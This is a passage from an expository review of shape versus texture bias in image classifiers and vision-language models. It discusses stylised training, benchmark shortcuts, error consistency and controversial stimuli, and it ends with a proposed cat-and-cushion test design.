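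They tested the result on new pictures, each of which shared its content with 99 others and its style with 99 others. For each picture, they searched for the 99 most similar ones, first by comparing the content parts and then by comparing the style parts. In the transformer Swin-Base, the search by style found 16 times as many pictures with the same style as the search by content did. The search by content found 5 times as many pictures with the same content as the search by style did. When *Q* could only reorder the units without combining them, both ratios were close to 1. Individual units therefore respond to a mixture of content and style, but weighted combinations of units can separate the two.

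The method also worked on several other types of network, though it recovered style poorly from ResNets. In small networks trained on other tasks, Saha and colleagues also deleted one part of the list to see which ability got worse. They propose similar behavioural tests for vision models as a next step, so their results for these models show what information the models encode, but not whether they use it. The results also provide little evidence about categories, because the matching pictures showed the same scene twice and the content part never had to treat two different cats as alike.

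### Training on stylised photographs

Geirhos and colleagues made Stylized ImageNet by redrawing every ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting chosen at random from a set of 79,434. A cat might have the brushstrokes of a seascape, so texture no longer indicated the label. They used a different style-transfer method from the one used for the cue-conflict pictures, so that the results would not depend on a single method.

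A ResNet-50 trained only on the stylised pictures had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% after ordinary training. The architecture was the same in both cases, so it doesn't force ResNet-50 to prefer texture. What the network learned also applied to ordinary photographs, since its top five labels included the right one for 82.6% of them. For a ResNet-50 with ordinary training, the top-five accuracy on the stylised pictures was only 16.4%.

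Geirhos and colleagues also trained BagNets, which use only small squares of a picture, on the stylised pictures. With squares of 9 by 9 pixels, the right label was among the network's top five for only 10.0% of pictures, compared with 79.0% for ResNet-50. They take this as evidence that a network must combine information from distant regions to classify the stylised pictures. But the BagNet with squares of 33 by 33 pixels still reached 48.9%, so the stylised pictures retain much useful local shape.

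The paper's title also states that a higher shape bias improves accuracy and robustness. For each of four kinds of training, the table shows ordinary ImageNet accuracy and a score for finding objects in photographs from another collection, Pascal VOC.

| ResNet-50 trained on | ImageNet accuracy | Object detection |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.1% | 70.7 |
| Stylized ImageNet | 60.2% | 70.6 |
| Both | 74.6% | 74.0 |
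| Both, then ImageNet again | 76.7% | 75.1 |

Only the last network was more accurate on ImageNet than the standard one, and by just 0.6 points. Object detection improved more, but only when training included both kinds of picture. The network trained on stylised pictures alone, which had a shape bias of 81%, detected objects no better than the standard network. The benefit may therefore come from more varied training pictures rather than from shape bias. Alternatively, shape bias may have helped this network while unfamiliarity with real textures held it back.

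The evidence for robustness is stronger. The network trained on stylised pictures was more accurate than the ordinary one under noise, low contrast and most other distortions, though its training pictures included none of them. On a separate test, training on both stylised and ordinary pictures improved results for 13 of 15 types of corruption and lowered the overall error score from 76.7 to 69.3. Blur, however, made the stylised network fail sooner than the ordinary one, even though blur removes fine texture before it removes an animal's overall shape. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that paintings contain many sharp edges and that the network came to depend on them.

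Hermann and colleagues found that ImageNet accuracy often fell as shape bias rose, which counts against a general link between shape bias and better performance. Stylised training can make a network more robust, but it changes the colours, contrast and edges of the pictures as well as how reliably texture indicates the category, so the gain can't be attributed to shape bias alone.

### New categories with several predictive features

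Training on stylised images leaves open whether a network keeps its preference for shape when it learns something new. In *The contrasting roles of shape in human vision and convolutional neural networks*, Malhotra and Bowers (2019) tested what networks learn when a simple extra clue also predicts the label. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and enlarged each picture to 50,176 pixels. In one experiment they changed a single pixel in each picture, and its colour and position depended on the category. Every dog picture, for example, had the same coloured pixel in the same place.

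VGG-16 and ResNet-101, both already trained on ImageNet, classified new pictures almost perfectly when each picture contained the pixel added for its category. Accuracy fell to zero when the pictures contained another category's pixel, and was no better than guessing when they had no added pixel.

VGG-16 came to depend on the added pixels even when it had first learned to classify the unaltered photographs. After further training with the pixels, it could no longer classify the unaltered ones. In another experiment, only three of the ten categories had the added pixel. The network classified the other seven from their normal appearance with nearly 90% accuracy, but still depended on the pixel for those three.

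A pixel that always matches the label predicts it better than the varied outlines of dogs do, so a network relies on the pixel, as expected. *Feature blindness* (Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers, 2022) made a fairer comparison by inventing objects whose shape predicted the category as reliably as the other clue did, and by testing people too. Each object consisted of coloured patches grouped into segments, and the arrangement of the segments gave it a shape. There were five categories, so guessing would give 20% accuracy.

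In each experiment, both shape and a second feature predicted the category. The second feature was the position and colour of one patch, the colour of one segment, the average size of the patches, or the colour of the whole figure. After training, the team tested the networks on objects with only the shape, objects with only the second feature, and objects that combined one category's shape with another's second feature.

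With the first three features, people relied on shape. When only the second feature was present, their accuracy was 20% to 24%, so they had apparently learned nothing about it. A ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet learned something about shape in most cases but relied more on the second feature. The team also calculated that an ideal learner without prior preferences would learn both shape and the second feature.

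Malhotra and colleagues then made shape less reliable, so that it predicted the category in only 80% of the training pictures, while the other feature always did. People still ignored the patch, segment and size clues, but ResNet-50 now relied almost entirely on them. The exception was the colour of the whole figure, which many people used too. Thirteen of 25 participants relied on colour when it was as reliable as shape, and 18 of 25 did when it was more reliable.

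Pretraining on Stylized ImageNet made the network use shape more, but it still used the other feature more than shape when that feature predicted the labels better. This happened even when the team fixed 49 of the 50 layers and trained only the last. The fixed layers must therefore have encoded the patches and segments as well as the shape, and the new final layer used whichever feature best predicted the labels. A network with a shape bias on cats and trucks won't necessarily use shape for new categories.

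Distraction by shape does not fully explain why people ignored the local clues. In a further experiment, the objects had no consistent shape, and only one other feature distinguished the categories. People reached 98.7% accuracy with the colour of the whole figure and 52.4% with patch size, but stayed at chance with the colour of one segment (21.5%) and with the single patch (17.5%). The network learned all four. Telling people which feature to look for, and showing each picture for three seconds instead of one, did not noticeably help.

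Malhotra and colleagues suggest that limits on memory and attention prevent people from learning such features. This plausibly explains why people differ from networks, which can compare many details across the training pictures. A few rounds of stylised training are also a poor substitute for people's lifetime of experience with real objects. Whatever its cause, the human preference for shape was a disadvantage here, because it led people to miss a clue that was always right.

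### A training schedule modelled on infant vision

Newborns have blurred vision, with little contrast and hardly any colour. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) tested whether networks benefit from starting with similarly poor vision. They combined decades of measurements of human vision from birth to age 25 and changed the training photographs to match vision at each age. Each pass through the photographs represented one, two or four months of a person's life.

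To simulate the growth of visual acuity, the team blurred the early pictures heavily and later ones less. They mixed each colour photograph with a grey copy and increased the share of colour with age. To simulate contrast sensitivity, they split the picture into wave patterns of different widths, from broad areas of light and dark to fine detail. They removed every pattern weaker than the threshold

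T = P × β × (1 − C) / max(t/λ, 1),

where P is the strength of the strongest pattern in the picture, C is human contrast sensitivity at age *t* in months (on a scale from 0 to 1), and β and λ are constants that set the starting threshold and how fast it falls. As *t* and C increase, the threshold falls and more of the picture remains.

Standard training on Ecoset gave ResNet-50 a shape bias of 34% and an accuracy of 63.0%. The schedule that best preserved accuracy raised these to 70% and 65.0%. A second version reached a shape bias of 83% but lost about four points of accuracy, and a third reached 90%. The schedule also raised shape bias in eight other architectures, including vision transformers. Lu and colleagues call the resulting reliance on shape the strongest yet reported, but Imagen scored 99% on the same kind of test.

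The contrast schedule had the largest effect. Used alone, it gave a shape bias of 73%, compared with 41% for blur alone. Fine detail may still matter, because fine patterns in photographs are usually much weaker than coarse ones, so the contrast threshold probably removes much of the fur as well. Presenting the same levels of blur, contrast and colour in random order lowered the network's shape bias.

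Lu and colleagues also used IllusionBench, a set of 6,874 pictures in which the elements of a scene form a larger shape. The table shows how often models named the shape rather than something else, such as the scene.

| Model | Shape named |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard training | 8.7% |
| ResNet-50, stylised training | 14.3% |
| GPT-4o | 15.2% |
| ResNet-50, schedule favouring accuracy | 16.4% |
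| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 21.2% |
| ResNet-50, schedule favouring shape | 36.2% |

The schedule favouring shape gave the best result, but the network still missed the shape in almost two-thirds of the pictures. Training on stylised pictures produces a high shape bias on cue-conflict pictures but helped little here. This fits the suspicion that it teaches local contours more than overall arrangement. The multimodal models in the table are no longer current, so their scores are weak evidence about the models of 2026.

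The schedule also made networks more robust. Their accuracy under heavy noise, blur or simulated bad weather was about twice that of the standard network. In one test on images with pixels altered to cause errors, accuracy rose from 11% to 39%. The blur result is weak evidence that recognising shape helps, because these networks had seen blurred pictures in training. The noise and weather results are better evidence, because the schedule included neither. However, training with varied contrast could improve those results even if the networks had not become better at recognising shape.

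### Generating pictures as well as naming them

Imagen's high shape bias may come from learning to generate pictures or from other ways it differs from ordinary classifiers. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) varied the training goal while keeping the architecture and the photographs the same.

Discriminative training teaches a network the probability of a label given a picture, p(y|x). Generative training teaches it how probable the picture itself is, p(x). The two add up to the probability of the picture and label together:

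log p(x, y) = log p(y|x) + log p(x).

The team obtained both from the same list of label scores. The softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. Adding 5 to every score leaves the answer unchanged, so ordinary training does not determine the overall level of the scores. The new method uses this level to represent how probable the picture is, with

p(x) proportional to Σ exp(z_i),

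where z_i is the score for label *i*. Generative training raises this sum for real photographs and lowers it for pictures that the network generates itself. A setting α controls the mixture, from purely discriminative training at α = 0 to purely generative training at α = 1.

Shape bias rose steadily with the generative share and reached about 70% in the best mixed networks. The score at α = 1 is unreliable because that network never learned to name categories. Chang Ortega and colleagues explain that texture may be enough to choose a label, but that a network has to represent how a whole picture fits together to judge how probable the picture is. They also claim more broadly that networks are most human-like when they balance the two goals. For this test, that claim seems to depend on considering accuracy alongside shape bias, since shape bias kept rising with the generative share.

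The team also raised a trained network's shape bias by adjusting a cue-conflict picture, step by step, to increase the probability the network gave it. This worked when α was at least 0.3 and had almost no effect at α = 0. However, the adjustment weakened the picture's texture, so part of the gain came from making the picture easier.

These results suggest that the training goal can matter more than Hermann and colleagues' experiments indicated. Those experiments included one generative method, which gave ResNet-50 a shape bias of 31.9%, compared with 21.9% for training on labels. The new comparison is better controlled, but only the mixed networks, not the purely discriminative one, also learned from pictures they had generated. The higher scores could also come from local contours, since the team's six tests included neither anagrams nor look-alikes.

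## Designing tests that a model cannot pass by shortcut

Networks that learned to generate pictures may have reached their high shape bias by a *shortcut*, a way of getting the right answers without the ability the test was meant to measure. The same may be true of many other scores in this field. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, describe a network that has to tell pets from wild animals. Owners often photograph pets with phones, while professionals photograph wild animals with better cameras, so the network could do well by detecting traces of the camera. It could even be more accurate than a network that relied on the animals themselves.

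Designers usually build a test to block one particular shortcut. Models in the same family, which share an architecture or training method, tend to share shortcuts. A test that stops convolutional networks from using fur texture may still let a vision-language model guess from the wording of the question. Two models from different families can therefore get the same score even though their abilities differ.

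### Higher shape bias without better shape recognition

Doshi and colleagues tested three ways to raise a network's shape bias on cue-conflict pictures: training on stylised pictures, adversarial training and top-k sparsity. In adversarial training, the network learns from pictures with small pixel changes chosen to cause errors. Top-k sparsity keeps only the most active units in each layer and sets the others to zero. All three methods raised shape bias substantially but hardly raised the share of anagram pairs that the networks named correctly. Larger pixel changes in adversarial training raised shape bias further but did not improve that share.

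The team also removed the texture behind the objects in the cue-conflict pictures. This raised the shape bias of ordinary networks about as much as stylised training had on the original pictures. When they mapped which parts of a picture most influenced a ResNet-50 trained on stylised pictures, they often found small textured fragments instead of the whole object.

Kim and colleagues used a very different test and also found evidence that adversarial training raises shape bias without improving shape recognition. They tested 12 adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50. On cue-conflict pictures, these networks shifted further towards shape than networks whose training should encourage the use of shape. On REFINED-BIAS, which measures shape and texture with separate pictures, the adversarially trained networks showed no significant shift and were no more sensitive to either cue.

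Stylised training barely changed the anagram score but raised shape sensitivity on REFINED-BIAS, probably because the shape pictures in REFINED-BIAS keep local contours, while anagrams require a model to recognise how larger parts are arranged. Stylised training may improve recognition of local contours but not of the arrangement of larger parts.

Lowering a network's numerical precision gives a clearer case, because it teaches the network nothing. Computers usually store each number in a network with 32 bits, but engineers often round the numbers to save memory. A 2-bit number can take only four values. When Kim and colleagues lowered the precision of several ResNets step by step, the networks' shape-bias ratio on cue-conflict pictures rose while their ImageNet accuracy fell. On REFINED-BIAS, their sensitivity to both shape and texture fell. The shape-bias ratio can therefore rise even as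 shape recognition gets worse, as it did when Wolff and Wolff shrank the objects.

The relation between shape bias and accuracy also differs between model families. *Connecting metrics for shape-texture knowledge in computer vision* (2023) compares 624 networks trained on ImageNet. The correlation was 0.45 across all of them. It was 0.78 among the convolutional ResNeXt networks, but 0.22 and not statistically significant among the ViT vision transformers.

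Kim and colleagues, like Hermann and colleagues before them, found that models with a stronger shape bias tended to be less accurate when only the training varied, but more accurate when only the architecture varied. A rise in shape bias is therefore poor evidence of a better model unless researchers know what produced it.

### Blurring the pictures

Wolff and colleagues raised shape bias without changing the model. Besides shrinking the pictures, they tried a Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. The table gives the results for a blur with a width (standard deviation) of 2.5 pixels. Accuracy and error consistency come from a benchmark of 17 sets of altered pictures, including noisy photographs, sketches and silhouettes. Error consistency, the κ that Athreya and Malladi used for silhouettes, measures how much two observers' mistakes fall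 on the same pictures.

| | Shape bias | Accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96% | 72% | 0.43 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H-14 | 60% | 78% | 0.28 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, blurred pictures | 96% | 72% | 0.37 |
| Imagen | 99% | 71% | 0.31 |

Blurring the images gave OpenCLIP the same shape bias as people without changing its weights, so the model had learned nothing new about shape. Blur removes fine texture but leaves most of the outline. With stronger blur, shape bias kept rising, but error consistency with people peaked and then fell.

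Moderate blur may also correct an unfair comparison. People saw each picture for only 200 milliseconds, and at such short durations human vision is more sensitive to coarse patterns than to fine ones. Wolff and colleagues compared their blur with earlier measurements of human contrast sensitivity and found the best fit at a width of about 2.5 pixels, which also worked best on the benchmark. When they filtered the pictures with the human sensitivity curve instead, error consistency was 0.365, almost as high as with the blur. The blurred pictures may therefore contain roughly the information that people could use.

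The exact gain is less certain because the team compared blur strengths on the same pictures they used for scoring. They also trained a filter to maximise error consistency on all the pictures, keeping none back for testing. The filter reached 0.38, but they acknowledge that it may have fitted peculiarities of those pictures.

These results weaken the argument that Imagen has a high shape bias because it learned to generate pictures. OpenCLIP reached almost the same shape bias without learning to generate pictures, so a high score doesn't require generative training. Such training could still contribute, because a difference in picture size can't explain Chang Ortega and colleagues' results.

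### Comparing individual errors

Two observers can both be right 72% of the time and still fail on different pictures. Wichmann and Geirhos therefore regard agreement on individual pictures as a much stricter requirement than equal accuracy. Wolff and colleagues write error consistency in a form that makes its limits easier to see:

κ = 2(r − pq) / (p + q − 2pq),

where p is the model's accuracy, q is the person's accuracy and r is the share of pictures that both name correctly. If their errors are unrelated, r equals p × q and κ is 0.

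The highest possible κ depends on the two accuracies. Suppose a person names 72% of the pictures correctly and a model names 90%. At best, the model is right on every picture that the person gets right, so r is 0.72 and κ is 0.44. If the model names every picture correctly, κ is 0 whatever the person does. A model that is much better than people will seem unlike them. Wolff and colleagues calculated that no set of answers could have an average κ above 0.674 on their benchmark, and that a model would need an accuracy of only 67% to reach it.

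Part of the gain from blurring could come from this effect, since OpenCLIP's accuracy fell to the human level. It is probably a small part. With accuracies of 78% and 72%, κ could be as high as 0.84, so the difference in accuracy alone would not hold it down to 0.28. (This is only a rough check, because the benchmark averages over many conditions with different accuracies.)

In Athreya and Malladi's silhouette test, accuracy and error consistency ranked 37% of model pairs in opposite orders. Models that agreed well with people on one of the study's four tasks often did not on another, with rank correlations between tasks of 0.15 to 0.62. A human-like pattern of errors on silhouettes is therefore weak evidence of human-like vision in general.

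Error consistency also doesn't show which cues a model uses. The calculation treats every wrong answer alike, so a person who calls a cat a dog and a model that calls it a truck count as agreeing. A person and a model may also fail on the same picture because its quality is poor. Error consistency can show that two models with equal accuracy differ, but finding out how requires pictures that separate the cues.

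### Programs that make the pictures

Researchers made the cue-conflict pictures and the anagrams with neural networks, which may have given some of the tested models an advantage. Style transfer defines texture by how strongly a convolutional network's filters respond together. Kim and colleagues object that this definition reflects the network's features rather than what people perceive as texture.

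Style transfer usually uses VGG-19, so a network with similar filters might detect the transferred texture especially well, which would lower its measured shape bias. VGG-16 did have the lowest shape bias of the four networks that Geirhos and colleagues first tested, but ResNet-50 was close behind, and four networks are too few to establish a pattern. A vision transformer might respond less to a texture defined by convolutional filters and so seem more shape-biased than it is. These are only suspicions, but researchers could test them by making the same pictures with a transformer's features and checking whether the ranking of models changes.

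Style transfer can't fully explain the texture bias, because convolutional networks also preferred texture when researchers cut shapes out of photographed textures. But the choice of pictures affects conclusions about other model families. Kim and colleagues tested three OpenCLIP models and found a significant shape preference in only one with cue-conflict pictures, but in all three with REFINED-BIAS. Three DINOv2 models preferred shape on both tests.

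The diffusion model DeepFloyd IF generated the anagrams, and its wolves look like typical wolves in the captioned pictures it learned from. SigLIP and EVA-CLIP also learned from captioned pictures, so they may recognise these wolves more easily than a network trained only on ImageNet. Both are among the highest scorers on the anagrams, which is consistent with this possibility but also with Doshi and colleagues' view that these models use arrangement better.

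DINOv2's high score is evidence against the simplest form of the suspicion, because the model learned without captions. However, its large training collection may also contain paintings like those in the test. Doshi and colleagues' larger set of anagrams can't resolve this, because a bias in the generator would probably affect both sets. Anagrams made by human artists, or by a generator trained differently, would be a better check.

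### Public pictures and common labels

The benchmark that Wolff and colleagues used takes its photographs from ImageNet's training set. A network trained on ImageNet has therefore seen the unaltered originals with their labels, while the people in the experiment probably had not. The network might recognise a noisy photograph partly because it learned the clean one. How much this helps is unclear, and it matters more for accuracy than for shape bias, since cue-conflict pictures have no correct label to memorise.

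Models trained on pictures from the web raise a similar concern, because Geirhos and colleagues' test pictures and the answers people gave have been public for years. Athreya and Malladi used 80 of the original silhouettes to test models from as recently as 2026. Some of these models may have been trained on the silhouettes, but this too is a suspicion. New silhouettes of the same 16 categories would help to test it, because a model that had memorised the old ones should do worse on the new ones.

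A model can raise its score by guessing common names, even if it hasn't memorised the pictures. Baranwal and colleagues saw signs of this with Pokémon and found the same tendency with real animals. On silhouettes, the models answered "afghan hound" more than 17,800 times in the ImageNet collection and "american crow" more than 9,000 times in the bird collection. If a test contained many Afghan hounds, a model could score well on them without recognising one. Using equal numbers of each category limits the benefit, and publishing how often each wrong answer occurs shows when a model is guessing this way.

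Baranwal and colleagues warn that training on their silhouettes would turn the test into simple pattern matching. Designers can prevent this by keeping the pictures private, but then other researchers can't check them for flaws. Making new pictures for each round avoids that problem but takes more work. Invented objects like the dax are unfamiliar to every model, but testing with them can't show whether a model recognises real categories such as cats.

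### Pictures and scores that block a known shortcut

The most direct way to stop a model from using shape to guess category is to cross shape with category, so that every shape occurs equally often in every category. Zeman and colleagues did this for coarse shape in their photographs. Crossing blocks only the cues that the designer has crossed, so a model could still have used the guinea pig's fur to guess its category. Each further cue also multiplies the number of pictures needed. Two categories, two shapes and two textures make eight combinations, some of which are hard to find in the real world.

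Matched pairs need fewer combinations. The anagram score counts a pair only when both answers are right. This rule works for any cue that the designer can match, but it heavily penalises models that have the ability being tested and make occasional mistakes. A model that names each picture correctly 80% of the time gets both right only 64% of the time if its errors are independent.

Scoring shape and texture separately solves the problem of the rounded ResNets, because a model that loses both abilities gets two lower scores. Separate scores don't show which cue a model follows when both are present, so researchers still need cue-conflict pictures.

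If a model can answer with any of its labels, it gets no credit for a category that was only its second choice. But this makes comparison with people harder, since nobody can choose sensibly from 1,000 labels in a second or two. A vision-language model can answer in any words, so someone must decide whether "kitten" or "pet" counts as "cat". Combining labels into categories can also still favour some categories over others. In the anagram test, Doshi and colleagues gave each category the highest score among its ImageNet labels. They counted eight labels as "tiger" but only three as "elephant", so "tiger" had more chances of getting the highest score.

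A control model shows whether a known shortcut is enough to pass, as the BagNets did for small details in the anagrams. Vision-language models need other controls, the simplest of which is to ask the question without a picture, as in the test of Qwen2-VL on illusory faces. A control's failure is weaker evidence when the control is a weak model, since a stronger one might use the same cue more successfully.

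### Pictures on which two models disagree

The methods above require the designer to know the shortcut in advance. Golan and colleagues instead search for pictures that two models classify differently, which they call *controversial stimuli*. If one model classifies a picture as a 7 and the other as a 3, a person's answer must disagree with at least one of them.

To find such a picture, they start with random noise and change the pixels step by step to raise a score. In its simplest form, the score is

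c(x) = min(p_A(7 | x), p_B(3 | x)),

where p_A(7 | x) is the probability that model A gives to "7" for picture x, and p_B(3 | x) is the probability that model B gives to "3". If A gives 90% to "7" and B gives 80% to "3", the score is 0.8. If B instead gives only 5% to "3", the score is 0.05, however certain A is. Some models can detect several digits in one picture, so the version that the team used also requires each model to reject the other's answer. They kept pictures with a score of at least 0.75.

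The first experiment compared nine models of handwritten digits. Thirty people saw 720 controversial pictures and 100 ordinary digits. They rated how likely each picture was to contain each digit, and could reject all ten. Most of the models were almost perfect on ordinary digits, so those digits could hardly distinguish one model from another.

The controversial pictures revealed large differences between the models. When both models had learned only to assign labels, the picture was often a pattern in which people saw no digit but each model detected one with high confidence, which counted against both. One network still detected digits in such patterns even though its training had included pictures without digits. The model that best predicted people's ratings had learned how pictures of each digit vary and chose the digit that best explained the picture. In a second experiment, with small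 photographs of animals and vehicles, the best model had learned both to assign labels and to estimate how probable a picture was. No model fully explained people's answers in either experiment.

The method cannot detect a shortcut that both models share, because they will agree and the search will find nothing. It therefore works best with models from different families. The test is also harder for the two models it targets than for a third, because the pictures were not designed to expose the third model's errors. Many of the pictures look unlike anything people normally see, so they show how a model responds to strange patterns better than how it responds to ordinary objects such as cats.

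To test category recognition, researchers could search a large collection of photographs for controversial pictures, as Golan and colleagues suggest, instead of generating them from noise. One example would be a photograph of a cow-shaped mug that one model classifies as a cow and another as a mug.

### The same conditions for people and models

A difference in scores may also come from the way researchers give the test. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* summarises Firestone's (2020) distinction between performance (how well someone does on a task) and competence (the underlying ability). A person who sees a picture of a cat for 200 milliseconds may fail to name it despite knowing what a cat looks like, and a model may fail because the list of labels has no suitable answer.

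*Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) uses three case studies to show how such comparisons go wrong. One concerns interpreting a machine's results as if a person had produced them, and another concerns the difference between a mechanism that is sufficient for a task and one that is necessary. In the remaining case, Funke and colleagues made the conditions of an earlier object-recognition experiment more equal for people and machines, and the reported difference between them disappeared.

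People and classifiers can't be tested under identical conditions, because a classifier can't look at a picture for longer and a person can't return 1,000 probabilities. Researchers have to decide which differences to remove. Blurring the model's pictures is useful for comparing how people and models use the same information, but less useful for finding out what the model does with the sharp pictures it normally receives. Researchers can avoid choosing between these aims by reporting results for both blurred and sharp pictures.

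### A small test with cats and cushions

To test whether a ResNet-50 and a vision-language model recognise cats as a category or respond to their shape, a researcher could photograph sets of four things. The table shows the right answers and those a model would give if it used only the outline, only the fur or only the face.

| Picture | Right answer | Outline only | Fur only | Face only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
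| Curled-up cat, face hidden | cat | cushion | cat | cushion |
| Round furry cushion, no face | cushion | cushion | cat | cushion |
| Standing hairless cat, face visible | cat | cat | cushion | cat |
| Smooth cat-shaped cushion, printed face | cushion | cat | cushion | cat |

Each set has four pictures, arranged as two pairs of a cat and a cushion. The curled-up cat matches the round cushion in outline, surface and lack of a face, and the hairless cat matches the cat-shaped cushion in the same three respects. A model that relies only on these cues, singly or together, must therefore give the same answer to both pictures in a pair, and so gets two of the four right. The researcher counts a set as passed only if all four answers are right, so this model fails every set, as does one that always answers "cat".

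The researcher takes new photographs and keeps them private until the test is over, so that models cannot have memorised them. She uses a camera instead of an image generator because generated images could favour models trained on similar material. She photographs everything on the same sofa, in the same light and with the same camera, so that neither the background nor traces of the camera reveal the answer. Because the outlines of real cats and cushions never match exactly, she trains a simple classifier on the silhouettes from half of the sets and tests it on the rest. If it does better than guessing, the outlines still differ and she needs closer matches.

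The test designer uses a similar classifier, built on a BagNet's features, to check for small details, such as a zip that appears on every cushion. She also asks the vision-language model the question with a blank picture to find out whether the wording alone suggests an answer.

In the main test, the vision-language model names the main object in its own words, and a grader who doesn't know where the answers came from sorts them into "cat", "cushion" and "other". ResNet-50's answer is the most probable of its 1,000 labels, so it gets no credit for ranking the right label second. Any breed of cat counts as "cat", and "pillow" counts as "cushion". Both models then repeat the test with only "cat" and "cushion" allowed, which makes their scores easier to compare. ImageNet has several labels for cats and one for pillows, which could bias ResNet-50 towards "cat", but that bias can't help it pass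 a set that also contains two cushions.

People take both versions, once with 200 milliseconds per picture and once without a time limit. The models receive sharp and blurred pictures. If the models differ from people in only one of these conditions, the difference is probably due to how the pictures were presented. Both people and models also name ordinary photographs of cats and cushions. A model that fails on those lacks the names or the basic ability, so its low score on the matched sets is weak evidence about how it uses shape.

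With two possible answers, a model that guesses at random passes one set in 16. In a test of 40 sets, it would pass two or three on average, and seven or more only about 1% of the time. The researcher reports the number of passed sets together with the accuracy on each of the four kinds of picture. If ResNet-50 calls both furry things cats and both smooth things cushions, it is probably using fur. If the vision-language model calls both cat-shaped things cats, it may be using either the outline or the face, because the two appear together in this design. A few extra sets with a faceless cat-shaped cushion would show which one it uses.

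Two models can still pass the same number of sets for different reasons, so she checks whether they fail on the same ones. She then searches a larger private collection for pictures of cats and cushions on which the models disagree, and asks people to name what each picture shows. She reports these results separately because she chose the pictures for being difficult.

The cats and the cushions must still differ visibly, or people couldn't tell them apart either. A model might learn that seams mean "cushion" and pass without knowing much about cats. The researcher can make this harder by choosing cushions with different telltale features, such as a seam, a dent or flat legs. She can also add other pairs, such as elephants and elephant-shaped teapots, so that a rule about seams no longer helps.
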